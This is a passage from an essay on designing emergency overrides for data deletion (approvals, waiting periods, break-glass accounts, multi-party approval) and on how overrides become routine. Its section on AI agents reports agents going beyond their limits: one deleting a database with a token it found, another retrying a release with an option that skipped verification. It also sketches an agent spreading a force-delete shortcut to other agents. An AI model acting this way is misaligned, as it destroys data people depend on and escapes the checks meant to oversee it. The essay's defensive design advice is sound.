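The system should look up each item on the list and show what it is, who owns it and how large it is. It can also compute a fingerprint of the list, a short code that changes if the list changes, and refuse to purge anything if the fingerprint no longer matches the one the approver saw.

Next, the engineer picks a reason from a short list of qualifying emergencies and enters the incident number. The list should not include needing the server's name back. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues recommend structured reasons like these because software can check them (*Design for Least Privilege*, in Google's 2020 book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*). Software can confirm that the incident exists, is still open and concerns this server, but it could hardly do that with a sentence typed in a hurry.

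The system then prompts the engineer to list the reversible steps they have tried. Here nobody can add storage, and moving data over the station's link, which carries only 1 GB an hour, would postpone the stoppage by 40 minutes. The engineer records both facts so that the approver can check them.

The engineer has to log in again before the request can proceed. Otherwise, a thief, a colleague or a program could make the request from a session left open on a laptop. AWS's *Break-glass access for Amazon EKS when federated identity fails* describes a check, for a service that runs customers' applications, that rejects anyone whose last full login was more than an hour ago. The check also ties each session to the operator's own username, because an audit trail can't reliably show who acted if people can enter a colleague's name.

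For very risky operations, Barrett and colleagues describe sending the request to the user's phone for confirmation, so an intruder who controls the laptop cannot complete it alone. A dishonest employee could still confirm their own request, so a second person also has to approve it.

The second person can judge a request properly only if it is narrow. "Purge these 240 GB of recordings" is easy to check, but "give Anna administrator rights for the night" doesn't specify what she will do with them. Barrett and colleagues also warn that engineers may feel unable to refuse a manager's request. They suggest letting approvers refer a decision to a security team afterwards, and consider the whole arrangement of little value if people can't say no.

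### The shortened wait

After approval, the purge should still wait for as long as the emergency allows. In this case that is an hour.

A one-hour delay is almost useless if nobody knows it has started. In the earlier model, where people took five days on average to notice and cancel a mistake, they would cancel fewer than 1% of mistakes within an hour. If the system instead phones the recordings' owner when the hour starts, and owners take 15 minutes on average to respond, they would cancel about 98%. The system therefore has to notify someone on call as soon as the hour starts and give them a way to cancel. AWS likewise advises sending alerts about emergency access to the people on call rather than to a ticket queue.

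During the hour, the system makes a last copy if the law allows it. Sending all 240 GB over the station's link would take ten days, but a reduced version with one still picture a minute might take half an hour. The copy should be sealed, kept where neither the engineer nor the approver can reach it, and given its own purge date.

The engineer's permission to use the override should expire automatically. It needs to last only long enough to submit the request, because the storage system's purge process deletes the data an hour later. AWS's emergency sessions can be as short as 15 minutes. If the permission stayed open until Monday, someone could use it for a second deletion that nobody had approved.

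The system writes a record at each step and stores it where neither the engineer nor the approver can change it. The record has to list each action. Barrett and colleagues point out that logging the start of an administrator's session does not show what the person did in it, and that a knowledgeable insider can easily bypass many session-recording tools. If the system cannot write a record, it should keep the data.

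Finally, other people review what happened. Teams at Google may go through the past week's emergency access at their weekly meeting, where colleagues know the work well enough to spot an odd request. For deletions, the review should happen before the last copy's purge date, while the data can still be restored.

### How much time the steps take

| Step | Failure it prevents | Minutes added before the purge |
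|---|---|---|
| name the exact files | deleting the wrong thing, or too much | 8 |
| give a reason and incident number | using the override for convenience | 1 |
| check reversible steps | destroying data needlessly | 6 |
| log in again | use of a stolen or open session | 2 |
| get a second person's approval | one person's error or malice | 15 |
| wait one hour | a mistake that both people missed | 60 |
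| make a last copy | total loss if the decision was wrong | 0 (30, during the hour) |
| notify the owner | an hour in which nobody objects | 0 |
| let the permission expire | a second, unapproved deletion | 0 |
| write the record | hiding or disputing what happened | 0 |
| review | repeating the same mistake | 0 (30, on Monday) |
| **Total** | | **92** |

The purge starts at 03:32. If it takes ten minutes, the server has space again at 03:42, 18 minutes before the pumps would have stopped. The people involved spend 32 minutes on the request and the approval, and the rest is the wait. (All the times are invented, and the approval could easily take longer at that hour.)

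If the disk had been due to fill at 03:30, the sequence would have been too slow. The team could then purge 15 minutes earlier by starting the one-hour delay when the engineer submits the request and letting the approver answer during it, though owners would sometimes get a call about a request the approver later refuses. If that is still too slow, the team has to shorten the delay. It should keep the fixed list and the second person for as long as it can, because together they take 23 minutes and prevent the kind of mistake Atlassian made.

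After the outage, Atlassian also added steps to its deletion process. It immediately blocked bulk site deletions, and later limited them to the services that needed to make them, such as customer support systems. It also committed to trying each new kind of deletion on its own sites first, then on gradually larger groups of customers. An emergency rarely leaves time for gradual deletion, but purging one file first and checking the result takes only a minute.

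### When login, the network or the approvers are unavailable

An override with this many steps depends on many systems, and an emergency may already have stopped some of them. Cloudflare had this problem in two outages in late 2025. On 18 November its network had serious failures for about two hours and ten minutes, and on 5 December it stopped serving 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. Both times, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), its own security systems kept staff away from the tools they needed to fix the problem. Some internal systems had also failed because they depended on the network that staff were trying to repair.

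During the November outage, some customers could not log in either, because Cloudflare's login page used Turnstile, its test for telling people from bots, and Turnstile was down. Customers who were not already logged in and had no API token could not change their settings.

Cloudflare already had break-glass procedures, but they gave only a handful of people access to few tools. By spring 2026, it had built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services.

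An unavailable deletion override is usually less serious, because the data stays hidden and intact until the ordinary purge. A failure of the *cancel* command is more dangerous, because a purge could go ahead while people who know it is a mistake are still trying to log in. The cancel command should therefore be the first to get a backup route. The storage system can also pause the countdown on every pending deletion whenever the cancel command is unavailable. If the cancel command failed at the pumping station, this pause would delay the purge there, so the team would have to decide in advance whether the pumps matter more than the recordings.

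The emergency override needs its own way to log in. Google advises against deriving emergency credentials from single sign-on, the shared login that staff use for everything else, because it may be the system that has failed. It also warns that short-lived credentials become a "time bomb" if an outage outlasts them. Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts whose credentials do not expire and whose login method differs from the one administrators normally use. The permission that the security key in the safe unlocks can still expire automatically after 15 minutes, even if the key itself works for years.

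The team should also create the accounts and permissions in advance. AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* points out that the tools needed to create them may be down during an emergency. AWS's EKS guidance names the network connection as the requirement that people most often miss. Without a way to reach the server, an engineer with a valid login and full permissions still can't do anything.

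Approvers can be unavailable too. Microsoft describes a case in which every administrator needs approval to activate their rights but no approver is left, so nobody can administer anything. AWS recommends naming secondary approvers and passing an unanswered request up the management chain, at any hour, until someone responds. At the pumping station, the system might call the next person after five minutes without a reply. If nobody answers, the safe default for most data is to leave it where it is.

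### Drills

Teams find out whether the override works by using it. A payment technology company tested the EKS design in more than 50 AWS accounts before moving them to a new organisation, and nobody lost access during the move. AWS recommends repeating the tests every quarter, including attempts that should fail, such as trying to get in without a second login factor or with a login that is too old. Without such tests, a team may discover months later that the system never enforced these rules.

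Staff need to practise using the override as much as the software needs testing. Google warns that confused staff, rather than broken technology, may make emergency tools useless, and recommends compulsory practice. Cloudflare held a drill for more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026.

A drill for a deletion override can use a dummy file of realistic size. The team takes the file through every step and checks that the purge destroyed it and nothing else. The team then repeats the request with no approver, with an old login and with a list altered after approval, and all three attempts should fail. It should also cancel one purge in the last few minutes of the hour, since people are more likely to need to cancel a purge than to complete one. Atlassian planned quarterly exercises in which staff practice restoring large numbers of deleted sites, using fake ones.

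### A separate account or a faster request

Two common ways to build an override are an emergency account and an expedited request. The emergency account has broad powers and stays unused until someone takes its credentials out of the safe. The expedited request goes through the normal deletion system with a shorter wait and extra checks, as in the pumping station case.

An emergency account works when the normal system is down, but it has serious drawbacks for deletion. Microsoft advises excluding such accounts from the rules that normally restrict logins, because those rules could block them during an emergency. As a result, someone who steals the credentials has great power and faces few checks. Google warns that accounts that bypass ordinary security mechanisms attract attackers. The account's user can also delete anything, because the second person approves only the login, not a list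 of files.

An expedited request keeps every step of the normal process, and most of it is familiar. Google recommends making emergency procedures as similar as possible to normal ones, so that people under stress can rely on habit. It also argues against a separate, rarely used emergency mechanism, because such a mechanism is less likely to work when needed. The weakness of an expedited request is that it shares parts with the normal system. AWS considers it a design fault for an emergency process to depend on the same login system as everyday work.

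The two pieces of advice are compatible if the steps stay the same and the systems they depend on have backups. The engineer fills in the same form but can log in with a security key if single sign-on is down, and the approver can answer by phone if the office chat has failed.

An emergency account is still useful for repairing the login system or the network. AWS's *Break glass access* reserves its emergency group for urgent work when the usual administrator is unavailable. For deletion, the account should only be able to restart the request system, not purge data. If an organisation decides the account must be able to purge, the storage system should still impose the one-hour wait, whoever is logged in.

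### Requests prepared by an AI agent

An AI agent can do much of the work before approval. At the pumping station, it could calculate how fast the disk was filling, list the oldest recordings and test the speed of the link in about a minute, instead of the 15 the engineer needed. But it should not be able to reach the credential that authorises the purge. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database found a token on the developer's machine, so telling an agent not to use the override is weak protection if the credential is on a disk the agent can read.

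AWS's rule allows a login to be up to an hour old, so an agent on an engineer's laptop could use the engineer's session 20 minutes after the last login. It is safer to require a new confirmation for each request, on a phone or a security key that the agent cannot operate. AWS also rules out giving its emergency role to any automated program, and calls such an arrangement "a standing administrative credential with a misleading name".

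Railway's built-in agent already works roughly this way. According to Abdelwahab, it prepares destructive operations, and a user reviews them before they take effect. The storage system should produce the description that the reviewer sees, because the agent's own summary will repeat any misunderstanding the agent has. If the agent has confused two folders, it may confidently describe the wrong one as "old test recordings".

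Teams whose agents handle incidents at night can reasonably object if the agent has to wake two people before it can free some disk space. They use agents so that engineers can sleep, and being woken repeatedly for routine repairs drives people out of the job. Waiting for people to respond also loses much of the agent's speed. In an example from AWS, its DevOps Agent links a fault to a software change made 47 minutes earlier, a connection that might take an engineer 30 minutes to find. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, promotes agents that can carry out repairs without waiting for a person to start them.

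Most routine night repairs are reversible, though. Agents can restart a program, undo a software change or stop a machine without destroying anything, so they can have permission to do these alone. They can also purge temporary files if the files are in a tier with no wait. The restriction applies only to data that someone might miss. Dynatrace itself describes people as staying in control of "what matters most".

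For that data, suppose, as in the earlier cost model, that 1% of deletions are mistakes and each mistake costs $200,000. An agent that purges without asking causes an expected loss of $2,000 each time. If it takes half an hour to reach a person who would catch every mistake, asking is worthwhile unless the outage costs more than $4,000 an hour. If a sleepy engineer would catch only half the mistakes, the threshold drops to $2,000 an hour. Many businesses lose more than that when their systems are down, so for them the objection is a serious one whenever no reversible step can end the outage.

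They can reduce the delay without giving the agent the credential. If the agent submits its request at 02:01, the hour can start immediately, and the engineer and the approver have until 03:01 to confirm it. The purge would then start about half an hour earlier than in the original case. If either doesn't answer, the request lapses and the recordings stay on the disk.

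## How emergency overrides become routine

The override at the pumping station takes 32 minutes of people's time, which is reasonable a few times a year. If engineers needed it ten times a week, they would look for a quicker way, and their colleagues might start approving requests without reading them. The override would then protect very little, even though every step was still formally required.

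No published study appears to measure how often people override a waiting period before deletion. The nearest evidence comes from hospitals, factories and people who supervise AI agents, and it applies to deletion only by analogy.

### How often people override other safeguards

Norwegian hospitals restrict which patients' records each staff member can open, but they allow two kinds of exception. For everyday needs that the rules did not foresee, staff can use a general exception by picking a reason from a list. The emergency exception is stricter and usually requires a written reason and a password. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system and concluded that staff used its exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions.

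Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, gives figures from Rostad's later research at eight hospitals in central Norway. In one month, staff used the general exception 54,096 times, or 17% of all the times they opened a record. They used the emergency route 67 times. The emergency route may have stayed rare only because staff could use the general exception instead, so its low count is not evidence that it was working well. An organisation that offers both an "expedited" deletion and a strict emergency override should therefore count uses of the two together.

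A warning can deter some people from using an override. In 2009 the Hospital S. João in Porto began restricting reports that contained genetic information to 11 doctors. Anyone else who tried to open one saw a warning and could continue only by giving a reason. Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues counted 385 such attempts in 15 weeks (*A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare*). Users continued in 54% of them and turned back in 46%. Farinha and colleagues note that new users could mistake the warning for a software error, so some of those who turned back may have tried again. Fifteen weeks is also too short to show whether people learn to click past the warning.

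Hospital wards often keep medicines in computerised cabinets. A nurse normally waits for a pharmacist to check the prescription, but can override the cabinet when a patient needs a medicine urgently. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* (Jung, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 54 papers on these cabinets. One of them, a 2022 study of a US emergency department, found that about 27% of overridden medicines had not needed the override, because the pharmacist finished the check early enough for the nurse to have given the medicine at the same time without it.

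Factory machines often have safeguards, such as a door that stops the machine when someone opens it. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) surveyed about 1,000 German safety experts and examined about 200 machines. According to DGUV, the federation of Germany's accident insurers, the experts estimated that people had permanently or temporarily disabled the safeguards on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines.

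The insurers repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, 839 respondents, mostly safety professionals, put the share at 27.2%. This is lower than the earlier estimate, and most respondents thought the practice had declined, but the fall may only reflect a different mix of industries. The earlier project had concentrated on metalworking, and the new estimate for wood and metal firms alone was 39.6%. Both surveys also rest on experts' estimates, not counts of machines.

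The most recent figures concern Anthropic's Claude Code, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most of the commands are harmless, so users could approve nearly all of them and still be careful, as long as they notice the dangerous ones.

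Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers answer permission requests and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but only about 5% did after answering 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing these requests with an automated check. Still, the artificial setting alone would not easily explain the drop in refusals.

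### How an exception turns into a habit

These figures suggest a loop in which each use of an override makes the next more likely. No study follows a single team through the whole loop, but there is some evidence for each step.

**The normal path is slow.** In the later German survey, 45.4% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently disabled movable guards, which operators have to open and close. Only 14.9% said the same of protective devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches into the beam and otherwise hinder work less than guards do. Light barriers may be harder to disable, but the tasks for which people disable safeguards also suggest that hindrance is a reason. Respondents most often named troubleshooting, when a worker needs to see the machine move with the guard open.

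People should rarely override a 30-day wait that they don't notice. But if a wait stops a nightly test from reusing its database name, someone has a reason to override it every night.

**Most overrides do no harm, so the wait comes to seem pointless.** Suppose that 1% of deletion requests are mistakes, as in the earlier cost model. A team that waives the wait 20 times has an 82% chance of destroying nothing that anyone wanted. The chance of at least one mistake doesn't pass 50% until the 69th waiver, and the team might not notice the mistake for months. If each mistake costs $200,000, those 69 waivers carry an expected loss of $138,000.

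In factories too, the total harm is larger than local experience suggests. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) attributes roughly 10,000 injuries a year to disabled guards, yet only about a quarter of the survey's respondents knew of such an accident at a company they worked for or supervised.

**Review becomes a formality.** The Norwegian guidance *Fact sheet 14 Access control* tells health organisations to follow up every emergency access as a departure from normal procedure. The general exception was used far too often for staff to follow up every use. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, it accounted for about 15% of all documents opened, and a third of its heaviest users did not consciously choose a reason from the list. When researchers interviewed 17 frequent users, about half called the exception irritating and the other half said you get used to it.

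Rostad and Edsberg found that the log was too large, and many of the recorded reasons too uninformative, for anyone to search it for misuse. At two minutes each, checking the 54,096 exceptions at the eight hospitals would have taken about 1,800 hours a month, the full-time work of 11 people.

Approval beforehand can become just as ineffective. In the earlier example of an agent trying to purge data at night, asking a person who caught every mistake was worthwhile if the outage cost no more than $4,000 an hour. If the person caught only 13.6% of mistakes, like Anthropic's testers, that limit would drop to $544 an hour. At 5%, it would be $200. Outages would cost most businesses more than that, so they would be paying for a delay that gave them almost no protection.

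**Exceptions become standing practice.** In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a permission request. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. Among respondents in German factories, 21.3% had seen the machine manufacturer's staff disable guards. Some reported that fitters explained how to do it, or that the machine arrived with a part for bypassing the switch.

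An emergency override for deletion becomes routine when a "force" option is written into a script or a runbook (instructions for staff on call). A new employee who follows the runbook has no way of knowing that the option began as an exception. The people who used to complain about the wait now skip it, so nobody has much reason to fix the normal deletion process, which stays slow for everyone else.

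Managers can discourage overrides from becoming routine or encourage it. In companies where managers tolerated disabled guards, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had them, compared with 22.9% in other companies. Respondents in the tolerant companies were also about twice as likely to report an accident (36.8% compared with 17.9%). This is only a correlation, and the same people judged both the managers and the machines. But a manager who praises a quick clean-up without asking how the team did it is probably encouraging more overrides.

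### How AI agents could speed up the loop

A shortcut that may take months to spread through a human team could spread among AI agents in an hour. Suppose an agent uses a force option to skip the deletion delay and free the name of a test database. It then adds "if the name is taken, delete with force" to an instruction file that ten other agents read, but doesn't explain that this was safe because the database was only a test. All 11 agents now skip the delay whenever a name is taken, even if the database belongs to a customer.

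This example is invented, but agents already do parts of it. Anthropic describes an agent whose command to release new software failed a preliminary check. The agent then retried with an option that skipped verification. People also turn past approvals into standing permission. According to *permission prompts*, Claude Code can search a user's old sessions for harmless commands that repeatedly prompted requests for permission, and propose a list to allow in future. This is sensible for a command that only lists files, but it would be dangerous for deletion, because the same command can remove a temporary folder one day and the only copy of the accounts the next.

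Automated checkers can make the same mistake about consent. Anthropic tested Claude Code's checker on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier.

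The pumping station's requirements for a fixed list and an open incident guard against this kind of reuse. An old approval does not cover a new list, and a saved instruction stops working once the emergency is over. Engineers can also remove much of the temptation with a better error message, such as "This name is unavailable until 5 January; choose another", which gives the agent a harmless way to continue.

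Automated checks can also help. Anthropic's checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and its performance did not fall as sessions grew longer. It could refuse many bad requests before they reached a person, leaving fewer for people to read. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single command. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but people do seem to think harder about a whole plan. That is a reason to ask them once about a complete list of deletions instead of 50 times about single files.

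### When the normal rule is at fault

Heavy use of an override may mean that the rule is wrong. If nurses have to override a medication cabinet every hour to treat patients, the hospital should change the cabinet's settings instead of blaming the nurses.

There is good evidence for this view. Hystad cites a survey of 395 Norwegian health workers in which 26.5% said that a lack of access had prevented them from doing part of their job. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concludes that access rules should follow the way care actually proceeds. In Porto, one of the most common reasons users gave for going past the warning was that they thought they belonged in the authorised group. Jung and colleagues summarise a US study in which a pharmacist-led review increased the number of medicines that nurses could take without a check from 80 to 106.

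The two explanations have opposite remedies. If the rule is wrong, tightening the override will make work harder and drive people to equally destructive workarounds, such as wiping a volume instead of deleting it. If the override has become a habit, shortening the wait for everyone rewards the habit and removes protection from data that needs it.

An organisation can tell them apart by sampling overrides and checking whether waiting would have done harm in each case. The emergency department study is a model for this because its test compared two recorded times and did not depend on anyone's memory. For a deletion, the reviewer can compare the end of the normal wait with the time when the harm would have begun. Waiting would have done harm if a disk was going to fill in two hours and the wait had 20 days left, but not if someone only wanted to finish a clean-up before the weekend.

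People shouldn't classify their own requests, since almost everyone remembers theirs as urgent. Reviewers also need to check whether a reversible step would have been enough. The medicine test was lenient here, because an override counted as justified whenever it got the medicine to the patient sooner, even if the patient could have waited.

Suppose a company has 200 deletions in a week and 40 of them go through the override. (The numbers are invented.)

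| Would waiting have done harm? | Overrides | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, and nobody could have foreseen it | 4 | real emergency | keep the override |
| yes, but the same problem occurs every week | 6 | badly planned capacity | add storage |
| no, and nobody would miss the data | 20 | wait too long for this data | move it to a tier with no wait |
| no, but someone might miss the data | 10 | habit | refuse such requests and correct the runbook |

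In this example, the rule or the planning is at fault in 26 cases and habit in 10. After the changes, 20 of the deletions no longer have a waiting period, and four of the other 180, or about 2%, use the override. If the company had banned the override instead, it would have blocked those four emergencies too.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If a larger company classifies 40 overrides out of several hundred and finds that 10 were made out of habit, the true share could easily be anywhere from 14% to 40%. That is enough to establish that the problem exists, but too imprecise to show that it has shrunk from one month to the next.

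The reasons people give can make the classification quicker. Rostad and Edsberg found many useless reasons in the Norwegian log, but the informative ones gave them starting points for redesigning the normal rules. If the form lists "need to reuse the name" as a reason that leads to refusal, with a link to instructions for choosing another name, the company learns how often names cause trouble without letting anyone skip the wait for that reason. Someone should review the reasons every quarter and adjust the tiers accordingly. Otherwise staff will notice that their answers have no effect and pick whatever is first on the list.

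### An override rate that triggers a redesign

The override rate is the share of deletions that go through the emergency override. A rising rate is a sign that overrides are becoming routine, and it appears long before anyone loses data. The simplest way to choose a limit is to base it on how many overrides people can properly review.

The review in the pumping-station example took 30 minutes. The table applies that figure to a company with 200 deletions a week and shows how long each review could last if reviewers had only two hours.

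| Override rate | Overrides a week | Time for full reviews | Time per override if reviewers have two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| 4% | 8 | 4 hours | 15 minutes |
| 10% | 20 | 10 hours | 6 minutes |
| 20% | 40 | 20 hours | 3 minutes |

If 2% of destructive operations use the emergency override, a team can discuss every case in a weekly two-hour meeting. If that share rises to 20%, proper reviews would take half of one person's working week, and few companies would pay for that. They are more likely to keep the two-hour meeting and spend three minutes on each case, which is barely enough time to read the request.

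The limit follows from a short formula:

highest manageable rate = review hours available / (hours per review × number of deletions)

With four hours a week for reviews, this company can review 4 / (0.5 × 200) = 4% of its deletions. No study shows that 4% is a safe rate, and a company with fewer deletions could review a larger share of them. But above 4%, this company's reviews will get shorter or stop, whatever the policy requires.

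The override rate is noisy from week to week. At a true rate of 2%, this company would expect four overrides a week, but chance alone would produce more than eight about once a year. A four-week average is better because one busy week won't cause a false alarm, but a lasting rise will still show up within a month or so.

When override use crosses the limit, the override should stay available while the process is redesigned. Someone with authority to change the tiers should classify a sample of overrides by cause within, say, two weeks and fix the most common cause. Just asking staff to be more careful would leave the normal process just as slow.

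The override rate can also mislead. If an agent deletes 5,000 temporary files a day and the company counts them all, 40 overrides a week are only about 0.1% of deletions, which makes the problem easy to miss. The company should exclude deletions that have no waiting period and calculate the rate separately for each tier. It should also look for single scripts or teams that account for many overrides, because the overall rate can look normal even when one bad runbook causes repeated overrides.

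A falling override rate is not always an improvement either. Hystad describes how Sørlandet hospital, in southern Norway, gave staff wider access than it had first intended, partly because they found the exceptions cumbersome. A company could likewise cut its override rate to zero by abolishing the waiting period. So it should also track how much of its valuable data still has a full waiting period, and whether volume wipes and other equivalent operations rise when overrides fall.

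### Keeping the reviews manageable

Large hospitals have had to automate their reviews. The University of Michigan Health System collected more than 4 million access records in one week, according to Fabbri and LeFevre's *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011). Their software searched the hospital's other data for an explanation of each access, so that people would need to examine only the unexplained ones. It could explain over 94% of accesses, according to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026). If the same share applied to that week's records, people would still have up to 240,000 to check.

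Deletion overrides should be far rarer, which makes the same method more useful. The system already checks the incident and the file list before the purge. Afterwards, software can confirm, for example, that a disk was nearly full. If it could confirm 30 of the week's 40 overrides, reviewers would have 10 to examine closely. They should also check a few of the 30 at random, because a false incident report would pass the software's checks too.

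Software should err towards flagging too much when people will review the results anyway. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) recommends this for hospital logs, because reviewers never see the cases of abuse that the software misses. But if nearly every flagged case is harmless, reviewers will stop checking carefully, like Anthropic's testers after their fiftieth request.

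Reviews can also do harm if staff fear them. In the Norwegian survey of 395 health workers, 5.1% said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the system logged it. An engineer who expects a reprimand for every override may likewise let the pumps stop rather than use one. Reviewers should first ask what made the override necessary, and consider discipline only if someone lied or kept using the override after the team had fixed the cause.

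## Who may cancel, shorten or waive a pending deletion

An engineer who still has permission to use an override can keep using it after the team has fixed the problem that prompted it. A review may not discover this until the data is gone, so an organisation also has to decide in advance who may cancel, shorten or waive a pending deletion. Many people should be able to cancel a deletion easily, because anyone can request it again if the cancellation was a mistake. Shortening or waiving the wait should be hard and require several people's agreement, because nobody can reverse a wrong purge.

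### What a wrong cancellation costs

In the first example of the earlier cost model, a mistaken purge costs $200,000 and each day of waiting costs $5. Suppose someone cancels a correct deletion just before the purge, and the owner requests it again the same day. The data stays for another 22 days, which costs $110. If a few days of checking would settle whether the deletion is a mistake, cancelling is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 110 / 200,110, or about 1 in 1,800. If staff time raises the cost of a wrong cancellation to $1,000, the threshold is still only about 1 in 200.

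Taken literally, this would justify stopping every deletion for a check, given the model's assumption that 1% of deletions are mistakes. Few organisations have time for that, but someone with a specific doubt about a deletion shouldn't need permission to stop it.

If more people can cancel a deletion, someone is also more likely to stop a mistaken one. If each person independently has a 20% chance of noticing a mistake before the purge, one person catches 20% of mistakes, five catch 67% and ten catch 89%. But they have to be able to see the deletion. Microsoft says that only users with special permissions can list deleted key vaults on Azure, so a colleague who needs a vault may not know that there is anything to recover.

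### Separate permissions to schedule and to cancel

AWS customers can grant permission to schedule a key's deletion separately from permission to cancel it. Usually only key administrators have either permission, according to AWS's *Control access to key deletion*, but a company could let every on-call engineer cancel a deletion while only two administrators can schedule one.

The cancel permission is fairly safe to grant, because AWS leaves a key disabled after its deletion is cancelled. A thief with only this permission can stop an unwanted key from being deleted but can't use it to read anything.

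Separating the permissions to schedule and cancel a deletion does little against a stolen administrator account, since full administrators hold both. The thief could schedule a deletion with the minimum wait of seven days, then revoke everyone else's permission to cancel it. Defenders would need another administrator account to restore that permission. AWS also doesn't let users cancel a key's deletion from a different account, so a security team that works from its own account needs a role in the account that owns the key.

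### Splitting disabling from destroying

Google Cloud customers can require a key to be disabled before it is destroyed. Google Cloud tells customers who do this to create custom roles so that no user can both disable and destroy keys, which makes destruction a two-person process. Someone who steals one user's credentials could then either disable keys, causing an outage that a colleague can end, or destroy only keys that somebody else has disabled.

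Protection is weakest for a key that a team has deliberately disabled for a few months to see whether anyone needs it. A thief with the destroy permission can schedule its destruction without anyone else's help, and nothing new will fail because the key is already disabled. The usual waiting period still applies, so an alert about the scheduled destruction matters most for these keys.

### Approval by several people

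Azure's backup service can require a second administrator's consent through an object called Resource Guard. Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* describes a backup administrator who runs the vault that holds the backups and a security administrator who owns the guard. The backup administrator can't switch off soft deletion until the security administrator grants them a temporary role. According to Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup*, one administrator can shorten the soft-deletion period immediately if there is no guard and the customer hasn't made soft deletion permanent.

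However, the security administrator approves a role rather than a particular deletion, so the role's holder can carry out any operation the guard protects until someone revokes the role. The pumping station's fixed list of files avoids this problem. The guard also covers only backups, so a thief can still delete the live database they came from.

Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval (General availability)* (2026) announced a more specific control in August for the company's data platform. It covers changes to the retention time, which determines how long customers can recover deleted tables. According to Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval*, the requester must run the exact command the approvers saw within three days of approval, and a single rejection ends the request. The default is two approvals, but the requester's own vote counts if they are on the list of approvers. If a customer lowers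 the minimum to one and still counts the requester's vote, a requester on the list may not need anyone else's approval.

If every approver is unavailable, a Snowflake customer can ask Snowflake's support staff to intervene. This prevents a permanent lockout, but it gives an attacker a reason to contact support and impersonate the customer.

AWS's multi-party approval doesn't yet cover the deletion of keys or files. *What is Multi-party approval?* lists a few other operations, mainly access to isolated backups. If an attacker takes over a company's AWS accounts, the company can request access to those backups from a separate recovery account. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* recommends also managing the approval team in a separate organisation, where the attacker can't reach it.

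The principle that undoing should be easy is safe to apply only when undoing gives no one new access to the data. Cancelling an AWS key's deletion meets that condition, but this recovery gives whoever requested it access to a copy of the company's data, which is why it requires several people's consent.

Whatever the operation, the company has to decide how many approvals to require and from how large a group. The table assumes that a thief has a 2% chance of stealing any one approver's credentials in a year, and that each approver has an 80% chance of answering an urgent call in time. (Both figures are invented.)

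| Approvals needed | Chance that a thief gets enough credentials in a year | Chance that enough approvers answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2% | 80% |
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 99.97% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.04% | 64% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 99.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 94.2% |

Requiring approval from two of five people is a good choice for most emergencies. Requiring two of two is safer against thieves, but it would fail more than a third of the time. Even with five approvers, people leave or stop reading their email. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* explains that a request expires after 24 hours and that silence counts as rejection. Customers can send a test request to find approvers who no longer respond, and AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends doing so every 90 days.

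The theft column understates the risk if one person controls everybody's login. An administrator of AWS's login system could once get around multi-party approval by resetting approvers' credentials and voting as them. Since February, each approver has had to enter a six-digit code sent to their registered email address, according to AWS (2026). The code helps less if the same administrator also runs the company's email. Exemptions also weaken multi-party approval. Cohesity, which makes backup software, lets customers exempt individual users, and warns that the process can be useless if someone hacks an exempt account.

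### Locks that someone can lift and locks that nobody can

A company that doesn't trust any approver can use a lock instead. Object Lock, a feature of AWS's file storage service S3, prevents the permanent deletion of a file until a set date. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes. In governance mode, a user with a special permission can lift the lock. In compliance mode, nobody can, not even the root user, who has full control of the account.

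To override a governance lock, a user needs the permission to do so and must include an explicit instruction in the request. But AWS's web console adds that instruction by default, so a user with the permission can permanently delete a locked file there without deciding to override the lock. A company that uses governance mode should keep that permission off everyday accounts.

Object Lock is also a poor substitute for a waiting period, because a bucket's default lock starts when each file is created, not when someone requests its deletion. With a 30-day lock, a file that someone tries to purge on day 10 is safe for another 20 days, but the same request on day 40 destroys it immediately.

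A lock that nobody can lift also restricts the company that set it. If a company locks a customer's records in compliance mode for a year and the customer asks for erasure in the second month, the company can't comply on time without deleting its AWS account, which is the only way AWS offers to end the lock early. An attacker with permission to set locks could cause the same problem on purpose by extending them. AWS lets customers cap the length of a lock, and a company that holds personal data should do so.

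Azure Key Vault's purge protection, which even Microsoft can't override, does less harm of this kind because it lasts at most 90 days after deletion.

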